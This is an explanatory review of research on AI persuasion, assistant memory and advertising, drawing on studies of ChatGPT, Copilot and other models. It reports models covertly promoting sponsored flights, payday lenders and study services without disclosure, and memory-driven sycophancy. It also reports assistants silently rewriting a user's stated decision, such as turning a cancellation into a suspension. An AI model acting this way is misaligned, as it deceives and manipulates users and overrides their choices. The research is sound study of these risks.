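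The most persuasive models presented the most information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But telling a model to use facts often made it less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims seem to be a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

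In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen and researched the issues in advance. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

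AI could also influence what people did. After talking to it, participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group, whereas professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. But a conversation's effects on opinions and behaviour can be uncorrelated, a finding that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which used measures such as petitions.

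### How much personal information adds

Personalisation added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods, and none added more than one point. They gave the model the user's initial opinion and the reason for it, or trained it on this information along with nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that remembers a user's debts, quarrels and ambitions has much more information to use, and the experiment did not test how persuasive it would be.

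Personal details may also matter more for purchases than for politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive and affected how much those people were willing to pay.

In their own trial, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, a profile based on a questionnaire, or no personal information. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or more willing to accept impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had summaries accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions in a final task, but this was an exploratory result, uncorrected for multiple tests.

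An assistant may not need personal information to influence people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment in which 407 people considered a fictional decision, suggests that users tend to defer to an AI assistant over an expert even when the assistant's advice isn't personalised.

### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

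The effect appears to fade more slowly over time. If 40% of it survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% remained after 5 to 10 months. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and participants, but it suggests that a single conversation can leave a small change that lasts for months.

The effect of repeated conversations is much less clear. Ten conversations would move someone by 19 points if each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, but they might have little more effect than one if the later ones only repeated arguments the person had already heard. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes the effect of repeated, consistent answers as an open question.

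*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked how people discussed misinformation with an AI over a month. The share of their conversation that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. More agreement may have been sensible, since the AI was helping people reject false stories. But because signs of independent thinking did not increase in these conversations, people may have learned to rely on the AI rather than judge for themselves.

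### Changes that nobody asked the assistant to make

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instruction, so these results show what a company could do by adding one, not what assistants already do to their users. The X experiment, by contrast, tested a commercial product as people normally use it.

The best evidence of unprompted change concerns people's attitudes to assistants themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation, though they chose immediately afterwards. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, all groups became more accepting of people confiding in chatbots. Participants whose chatbot had no questionnaire profile also became less comfortable asking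 friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of this change could come from answering the same questions twice. Still, the results fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that using a warm model for a month increased people's interest in having an AI companion.

The fear that feeds shape people's preferences has some support, but less than public debate often implies. A ranked feed can shift opinions on current issues by about a tenth of a standard deviation within weeks, and the accounts people start to follow may prolong the effect. No experiment described here shows a feed changing anyone's party loyalty. But politics may be an especially hard test, because people hold many political views firmly and hear about politics from many other sources. Ordinary tastes, such as what to buy or which hobby to take up, could be easier to change, and these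 experiments did not measure them.

An assistant can probably persuade someone more effectively in a single encounter than a post can, because it can respond to objections and supply far more information. Feeds may still have more influence overall if people spend hours on them and seldom discuss contested subjects with an assistant. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, and few people may choose to argue about policy with a chatbot for ten minutes without being paid.

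The research lacks a long randomised trial of ordinary assistant use. The X experiment suggests that such a trial should begin with people who are new to the product, since switching a feature off may come too late to reveal its effect. Researchers could give some of them an assistant with memory, some an assistant without it and some neither, for a year or more, then measure their beliefs, tastes and purchases again several months after access ended. Detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations between two of these groups would take about 2,200 people, a small number for a large AI company. New users are becoming harder to find, but a company could run much of the trial by randomly staggering the release of a new memory or advertising feature.

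## What difference does long-term memory of one person make?

A company that ran such a trial might find that memory helps its users, because an assistant can give better advice if it remembers what someone is trying to achieve. It might instead find that memory harms them, because an assistant that remembers someone's beliefs can flatter them more precisely. The outcome depends partly on what the system stores about a person and which stored details it selects for each answer.

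### From conversation to stored note

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. The first version, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. These notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. In June 2026, it rebuilt memory around this process. The new system revises its notes over time, so a plan to visit Singapore in July later becomes a record of the visit.

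In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to offer dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it had been, and began extending it to Free and Go, the plans that carry ads.

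ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that there is no separate limit on how much chat history ChatGPT can refer to. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text with each request, so the system has to select which of this material to include.

### The recommender inside the assistant

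*Agent Memory as Recommendation* (Zhang, 2026) treats choosing which stored messages to include in the model's input as a recommendation problem. The current request corresponds to the user, the stored messages to the items, and the available input space to the page to fill. In one benchmark the system chooses from about 490 messages, and in a harder version from about 4,900. The selection is limited to 2,700 tokens, or roughly 2,000 English words.

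Zhang's system works in the same stages as a feed:

1. Two cheap searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning, narrow the history to 128 messages.
2. A small model scores each message on ten features, including its similarity to the request, its age and whether the user wrote it.
3. The system adds messages in order of score, skipping any that don't fit, until the space is full.

Some questions can be answered only by combining several past conversations, so a selection that misses one of them may be of little use. Zhang expresses this as:

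accuracy = accuracy with incomplete evidence + (accuracy with complete evidence − accuracy with incomplete evidence) × probability that the evidence is complete

Zhang's system found all the evidence for 94% of questions that spanned several conversations, while four competing methods did so for between 50% and 68%. If an assistant answered 85% of questions correctly when it had all the evidence and 35% when it didn't, finding all the evidence for 94% of questions would give an accuracy of 82%. Finding it for 60% would give an accuracy of 65%.

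This is a research system, and OpenAI gives only a general description of how ChatGPT selects memories. But any assistant with a long memory has to select from it, so it needs something like a recommender even if it shows no ads.

That recommender's training determines what it learns to select. Zhang used labels showing which messages contained the answer, so training did not reward keeping people talking. A company could instead train a similar ranker on thumbs-up ratings or return visits. The ranker would learn which facts about a person to bring up to get those ratings or visits, and the user would see only the finished answer.

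### What ChatGPT had written down

A feed's profile of a user is mostly numbers inferred by comparing that person's behaviour with other people's. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such "platform profiles" with the profiles that language models build, which can be written in ordinary sentences that the user can read and correct.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated it for research. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were phrased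 differently.

OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. Yet 7% of memory entries contained data that the GDPR specially protects, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. Just over half of all entries described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded desires, ranging from simple preferences to life goals, and 14% recorded emotions. One entry noted a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. A language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators less often on personal data (74%) than on states of mind (93%).

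The researchers' automated judge rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from what users had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user liked Nirvana.

A video app might infer an interest in career advice from what someone watches. An assistant's memory can also contain the worry behind that interest, along with the person's debts or family situation, because people mention such things when they ask for help. Since the assistant can address that worry directly, its memory is more useful to someone who wants help, but it is also more dangerous if the system learns to exploit the worry.

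The entries came from the older system of saved notes. Dreaming draws on many conversations at once, so current memories may reveal more. They may also be harder to inspect, because OpenAI says the summary it shows users can leave out details that ChatGPT uses.

### Why memory can make an assistant more agreeable

Many tests of sycophancy give the model no information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges. They measured how readily five models sided with the user when giving personal advice, with and without this background. A memory profile made from a student's chats increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15%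 more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from any long conversation in the input.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who again counted only inappropriate agreement, tested 14 models on messages written for invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely avoid it. A different person's profile had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4 points. A memory system that places the profile right beside the question may therefore raise inappropriate agreement the most.

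Extracting notes from conversations can cause more trouble than the model does. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and later asked the model a related question. The model received either the full earlier conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 adopted the user's error on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation or notes.

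| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes tended to keep what the user had claimed and lose the assistant's correction. When simulated users admitted their mistake, Mem0's rate on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the admission also came from the user and so tended to be kept. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced its rate from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved factual recall on a separate test. But the summaries could not reconcile new information with old, so they might work less well over years of use.

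Memory also strengthened correct beliefs. When the user had been right and the model wrong, stored notes led the model to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. These conversations were built around errors, so the rates don't measure how often memory misleads ordinary users, but they do show that a company can introduce sycophancy through its note-taking without retraining its model.

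### When the past overrules the present

An assistant can also give too much weight to what a user wanted in the past. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's accumulated picture of a person overrides their current instruction without permission.

In one of Yang's tests, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove a senior employee. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the position they had reached, such as an email offering the employee the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier discussion, and they always complied.

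Some models wrote the message a user asked for but changed the decision it was meant to convey. When a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board, 36 of 90 responses replaced the decision with a pause or a plan to go public later. In a separate experiment, 60 people asked an assistant with scripted answers to cancel an investment and received a letter that only suspended it. Three-quarters sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel.

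These histories came from a single conversation or a script, not from months of stored memory. A model may have good reason to question a sudden reversal, but quietly rewriting the letter, unlike objecting openly, may take the decision away from the user. One of Yang's cases shows an acceptable way to hold someone to an earlier resolution. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code, later asked for some anyway, and was delighted when it refused. The programmer had set that rule, so the assistant didn't have to guess which of the two wishes to follow.

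### Memory on the user's side

The programmer's case is a small example of what Vendrov and Nixon hoped a conversational recommender would do. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, extend the idea to everything a person reads online. They propose an agent that asks people about their goals, searches many sites and selects what fits those goals. A language model can judge a post by reading it, so the agent would not need click records from millions of people. Users could ask why it chose something and change the stated preference behind the choice.

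Liu and colleagues propose adding a "user-controlled intent layer" to the profile for temporary wishes and limits. A user could ask for nothing emotionally intense this week, or for shopping suggestions that put durability before prestige. The assistant would pass these instructions on to other services.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, such an agent would let the reflective self set rules before the impulsive self starts scrolling. In the earlier numerical example, a filter that reduced moreishness from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the value of a visit to the user from 1 to 4 but shorten it from 14 items to 11, so the platform would lose about a fifth of its viewing. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) predicts that the major platforms will restrict such agents, and Lazar and colleagues warn that agents built by the same companies would probably reflect those companies' incentives. They also acknowledge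 that many people prefer a feed that requires no effort, and that an attacker could hijack an agent holding a detailed model of its user.

For memory to narrow the engagement-wellbeing gap, several things would have to be true.

**The system's memory would have to distinguish considered goals from passing requests.** Dash and colleagues' results suggest that ChatGPT already stores many user desires, but a passing request and a long-held ambition can end up as similar notes. A useful record would include whether the user stated the goal or the system inferred it, and how long the goal should apply.

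**The assistant would have to retrieve the goal at the right moment.** Memory search generally ranks notes higher if they resemble the request. Someone who asks at midnight for a new series to watch is unlikely to mention sleep, so their resolution to be in bed by eleven may rank low just when it matters. The assistant would need to check standing resolutions separately.

The user would have to authorise the assistant to act on what it remembers, and be able to withdraw that permission. Otherwise the assistant must choose between the user's past and present wishes with no neutral standard for doing so.

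**The developer would have to reward progress towards the user's goal.** OpenAI's published aims for memory are to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current. An assistant could meet all three and still help someone spend more time or money than they intended. To check for progress, the developer would have to ask users weeks later whether they had slept more or saved what they planned, then compare them with users whose assistant had no memory.

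The first two conditions are engineering problems, and current systems already meet parts of them. The last two are harder for a company that earns more when people stay longer or buy more, because some users will aim to do less of both.

### The cost of leaving

A user who moves to another assistant has to explain everything again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching is psychologically as well as practically difficult when the assistant's record of the user includes intimate disclosures and ways of coping. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the most potent form of lock-in yet created. Both make theoretical arguments and don't measure how many people stay for this reason.

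If the argument is right, memory weakens one of the few checks on a company that serves its users badly, which is that they can leave. Suppose someone values an assistant's help at $10 a month more than a rival's, but only because the first assistant knows them. The company could make its service worse by almost $10 a month to that person, for example with more intrusive ads, before they had reason to switch. High retention would therefore be even weaker evidence that users were satisfied.

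Two features of memory limit the lock-in. First, much of it is text that another company's model can read, whereas a feed's numerical profile is of little use elsewhere. Dash and colleagues' participants could obtain their records, though a company may not hand over everything its system has inferred. Second, personal information goes out of date. In the economic model of *Beyond Provenance* (2026), the value of the personal part of a memory is multiplied by ρ²ᵏ after k periods, where a higher ρ means information stays accurate for longer. If ρ were 0.95 a month, 29% of that value would remain after a year. A new assistant could then catch up fairly quickly on current projects and moods, but an old allergy or a family history would still have to be carried over.

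Liu and colleagues point out that a profile that moves easily between services can also spread further than its owner intended, unless the owner can limit each service's access and revoke it later.

### Testing a system that treats everyone differently

An outside researcher can test a model without memory by asking it a thousand questions that any user might ask. If the model has memory, its answers also depend on the user's history, and nobody can test every possible history. Morosini and colleagues faced this problem on X, where they gave artificial accounts the same behaviour but varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see. Averaged over all accounts, these changes mostly had no detectable effect. They did have effects for particular types of user, but these were sometimes in opposite directions, so the average hid them.

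Rare effects are harder still to find. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A random sample of 80 people, the number in Dash and colleagues' study, would have an 80% chance of including at least one such user, but would typically include only one or two, too few to tell a pattern from an odd conversation.

Auditors of an assistant with readable memory have one advantage over auditors of feeds. They can change a single sentence in the memory, such as "has recently lost their job", ask the same question again and compare the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a similar comparison with matching and mismatched profiles. To do this with a commercial assistant, auditors would need test accounts that let them load invented memories and see which ones the system selected. Donated data show what a company stored but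 not necessarily what shaped a given answer, and OpenAI warns that the sources listed below ChatGPT's responses may be incomplete.

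## How does advertising affect what an assistant recommends?

ChatGPT chooses its ads in a separate step, and OpenAI promises that they do not influence the answers. An auditor who edits one sentence in such an assistant's memory might find that the ad below the answer changes while the answer stays the same. The ads may still influence the user, and another company could have its model promote products within the answers. Researchers have studied that kind of promotion much more thoroughly than labelled ads beside an answer.

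### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Once ChatGPT's ad system has inferred from the conversation what the user might want to buy, it looks for ads that fit. Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI's documentation puts relevance to the conversation first. The inputs include the ad's title and text, the page it links to and "context hints".

The matching ads then compete in what the documentation describes as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the standard form of such an auction, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. The winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up:

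price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a user asks for a week of dinner ideas and three advertisers bid for a click. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's formula may differ in its details.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurer | $6.00 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Cookware shop | $3.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Meal-kit company | $2.50 | 0.8 | 2.00 |

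The meal-kit company wins with the lowest bid and pays 1.50 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.88. The insurer would have to bid more than $20 to beat it. The weighting therefore keeps out most irrelevant ads and rewards advertisers for making their ads fit the conversation.

Suppose personalisation is on, and last month the user mentioned moving into an empty flat. This raises the cookware shop's relevance to 0.8 and its score to 2.40. The shop wins and pays $2.50 for the click (2.00 ÷ 0.8). OpenAI earns a third more from the click because ChatGPT remembered the move, and the user may also benefit if they need pans.

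If "relevance" measures the probability of a click, the auction ranks ads by how much each advertiser would be willing to pay to show them. If relevance measures usefulness to the user, the company will sometimes show an ad that earns less.

The score can also contain errors that favour particular companies. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested a language model on 2,000 pairs of searches and retail ads, changing the retailer named in each ad. The model's average relevance score varied by about five percentage points between retailers. In an auction like the one above, a favoured retailer would win more often and pay less per click, even if nobody intended it.

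The winning ad appears below the answer. How often users see one depends heavily on the subject. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026), which covers American desktop users, also reports that ads were becoming more common in conversations about shopping. OpenAI kept ads away from health topics during its first test, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads, having changed its rules four times since March (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left room for new ad formats and new ways of selling ads.

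### Paying for a decision

If a service charges advertisers by the click, its ad income is the number of ads people see, multiplied by the share they click and the price per click. A social feed can show people more ads by keeping them scrolling longer. Its advertisers are mostly trying to catch the attention of people who came for something else.

People often come to an assistant with a decision to make. An advertiser will pay more to reach someone who is about to choose a hotel than someone who is watching videos, so a short conversation with an assistant can be lucrative. Search engines have long sold ads this way, but they usually have less information about the decision. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives the example of a family holiday, where a chatbot may have information about the budget, the dislike of long flights and the two destinations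 still under consideration.

The conflict of interest is probably concentrated in a small share of conversations. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, cite an estimate that recommendations of products and services made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. In September 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called a product the best in 73% of them. If users follow such definite advice, even a small bias in it could change what they buy.

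### What Microsoft optimised in Copilot

Microsoft's ad system for its assistant Copilot uses the assistant's answers as well as the user's messages, because products or places mentioned in an answer can clarify what the user needs. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three main parts. A gate determines whether an ad suits this point in the conversation. If so, a language model called the orchestrator writes as many as three search queries for ads and selects three ads from the results. An evaluator, used only in training and testing, scores the selection.

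The gate learned from conversations that people had labelled according to Microsoft's guidelines. In training, it lost two points for showing an ad at a moment labelled unsuitable and one point for missing a suitable one. When a user asked which shade of concealer would suit them, the gate showed no ad, since the assistant could answer without sending the user to a shop. GPT-5, given the guidelines as instructions, would have shown an ad.

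The orchestrator earned rewards for choosing ads that were relevant to the conversation and different from one another. These rewards did not depend on revenue. Because they covered only the current conversation, the orchestrator earned nothing for changing what users would want next month.

Microsoft then tested the system on Copilot's users for 20 days. Revenue per thousand rose by 22%, and ad coverage, the share of opportunities filled with ads, rose by 74%. The effect on total income depends on what "thousand" refers to. If it means a thousand Copilot replies of any kind, total income rose by 22% and each reply with ads earned about 30% less than before. If it means a thousand replies with ads, total income more than doubled.

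Zuo and colleagues report no measure of how users fared in this experiment, such as whether they returned or were happy with what they bought. The extra ads may have been welcome if the older system had missed many moments when an ad would have been useful. In offline tests, the new system's ads scored 82% higher for relevance, but the same evaluator had also supplied the training rewards. A system usually scores well on the measure it was trained to improve, whether or not users agree with the scores. A company that looked only at revenue and coverage would have launched the system regardless of its effect on users.

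### What happens when the model does the selling

The documented ads in ChatGPT and Copilot appear below the answer. The next experiments instead tested a model instructed to promote sponsored options in the answer itself, which OpenAI says it does not do. The results therefore show what a company could achieve by letting sponsors influence its answers, not what ChatGPT does.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive the book they chose. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models.

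| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported noticing any promotion, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted.

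Moving from a search page to a chat made no statistically significant difference when the model described every book neutrally. The large increase came from telling the model to persuade. ChatGPT's current design, which puts an ad below an independent answer, is more like the neutral chat. That is somewhat reassuring, although the experiment did not test this layout.

Labels and a warning reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People can learn from a label that a book is sponsored, but not which of the model's arguments to distrust or what it has left out about the other books. The models praised the sponsored books warmly and wrote about 67 more words on each, but how they treated the other books better predicted what participants chose. They often attached warnings to those books or gave them flat, cursory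 descriptions. They rarely made up information. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed.

The participants' choices were not obviously bad for them. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call the effect modest, but because only about a third had kept their books, the number of keepers in the persuasion groups fell by roughly one-seventh.

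Participants were choosing a free book from lists of popular titles, so they had little at stake. People spending their own money might resist more, and users might become suspicious over time, which a single session can't test. But advertising could also be more effective outside the study. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, while a real advertiser could use an assistant's memory to target the people most likely to want its product.

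*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that put personalised ads in its answers. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants in the experiment often failed to recognise the ads and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads. If real users rated answers the same way, training on their ratings would not remove hidden promotion and might encourage it.

### How models handle a conflict of interest

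Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models more discretion than Salvi and colleagues, whose models had clear instructions to persuade. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions that named the sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to favour them. When a user wanted help choosing a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

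Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers also ran tests in which the sponsor was a study service the user didn't need or a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high cost. In the payday lender test, the user was in financial trouble, and the model had instructions to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

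| Model | Recommended the costlier flight | Mentioned a study service while solving a maths problem | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | at least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | at least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model put the user first in every test. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study services but often suggested the lenders, while Claude Opus 4.5 did the reverse. So a company can't assume that a model that behaves well with one kind of sponsor will behave well with another.

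In a further test, the user asked to book a flight with a named airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast always mentioned a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of cases. Across the models, about 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative did not disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so fact-checking the replies would not have revealed the problem.

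Instructions to put the customer first helped with most models but were not a reliable safeguard. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among them. This may be because they directly ordered the models to persuade, whereas Wu and colleagues' instructions left more room for a model to decline, so differences in training could show. If so, a developer can train a model to resist mild commercial pressure, but that training may offer little protection against a company determined to use the model for selling.

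The user's apparent wealth also affected the recommendations. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose jobs or circumstances suggested that they were well off, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was also large for Gemini 3 Pro, which recommended the flight to 74% of well-off users. Its rate for poorer users is 27% in one place in the paper and 0% in another.

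A model that spares poorer customers a bad deal gives some weight to their interests. But the wealthier customer loses the same amount of money on a similar flight, and may never learn why. Wu and colleagues put the clues to wealth in the request, but an assistant with memory could already have them from a user's old questions about a pay rise or a second home.

### Do these results hold up?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' main experiments on 12 models, only two of which, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among the original 23. The other ten, all with downloadable weights, recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, less often than the original results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had since changed the model.

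All ten downloadable models also showed the difference by wealth, although it was statistically significant in only three of them individually. Maier and colleagues also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The recommendations seemed to depend on whether the customer could afford the flight rather than on the site's profit.

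The payday-loan result was the most consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. A keyword search identified these cases, so the result did not depend on another model classifying the responses correctly.

In the flight study, the researchers used language models to classify the replies. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% for the same 1,000 replies, depending on which model judged them. The exact percentages in both papers are therefore less certain than the broad pattern. Users could nearly eliminate the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a neutral comparison table.

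Both teams tested models with instructions the researchers made up, rather than finished consumer products, and newer models may behave differently. Their results show that a company can't rely on a model's ordinary training to protect users once the model's instructions include sponsorship.

### What audits of live ads have found

The first detailed audit of ChatGPT's real ads appeared in August 2026. Communicate Online reports that Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 artificial accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per hundred. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that ads were much more common when the accounts asked about products, appearing in 10% to 14% of those sessions.

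The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and about 57% of all the ads came from retailers and information businesses. These ads look much more like ordinary online advertising than like the persuasive bookseller in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an ad were about 2% lower. An extra $20,000 would reduce the odds by about a third, lowering a 12% chance of an ad to about 8%. The audit found no significant relationship with race, but it was too small to rule one out.

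The researchers could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers might have targeted certain areas, or the system might have assigned the accounts different values. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no ads, so if better-off people are more likely to subscribe to them, the real gap between richer and poorer users could be wider than the one between these accounts.

An assistant's answers could still favour advertisers even if the ads appear in a separate box. To test for this, auditors could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often each advertiser's products appear in the answers. They would need to repeat the questions many times, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the recommended products often changed when they asked the same question again. If a product appeared in 20% of answers without ads and 25% with them, detecting the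 difference reliably would take roughly 1,100 answers from each group. Lurie's team has shown that much larger audits are feasible. But the comparison would miss any favouritism that affected users with and without ads equally.

Auditors would also have to use the product that consumers use. ChatGPT's website and its version for software developers answered identical questions moments apart, and only 12% of the websites they cited were the same.

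Sponsored material can get into an assistant's answers even if the assistant's owner doesn't sell placement in them. Assistants increasingly use outside tools, many of which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool providers that insert ads into the results the model reads while preparing its answer. A company that wants to guarantee independent answers would have to control these ads as well as its own.

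### What a stable trust score can show

OpenAI (2026) said in March 2026, when it announced plans to show ads in more countries, that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. Ads had been running for less than two months. The statement is plausible, since the ads were labelled, separate from the answers and still fairly rare. It is evidence that the ads did not noticeably annoy or alarm users.

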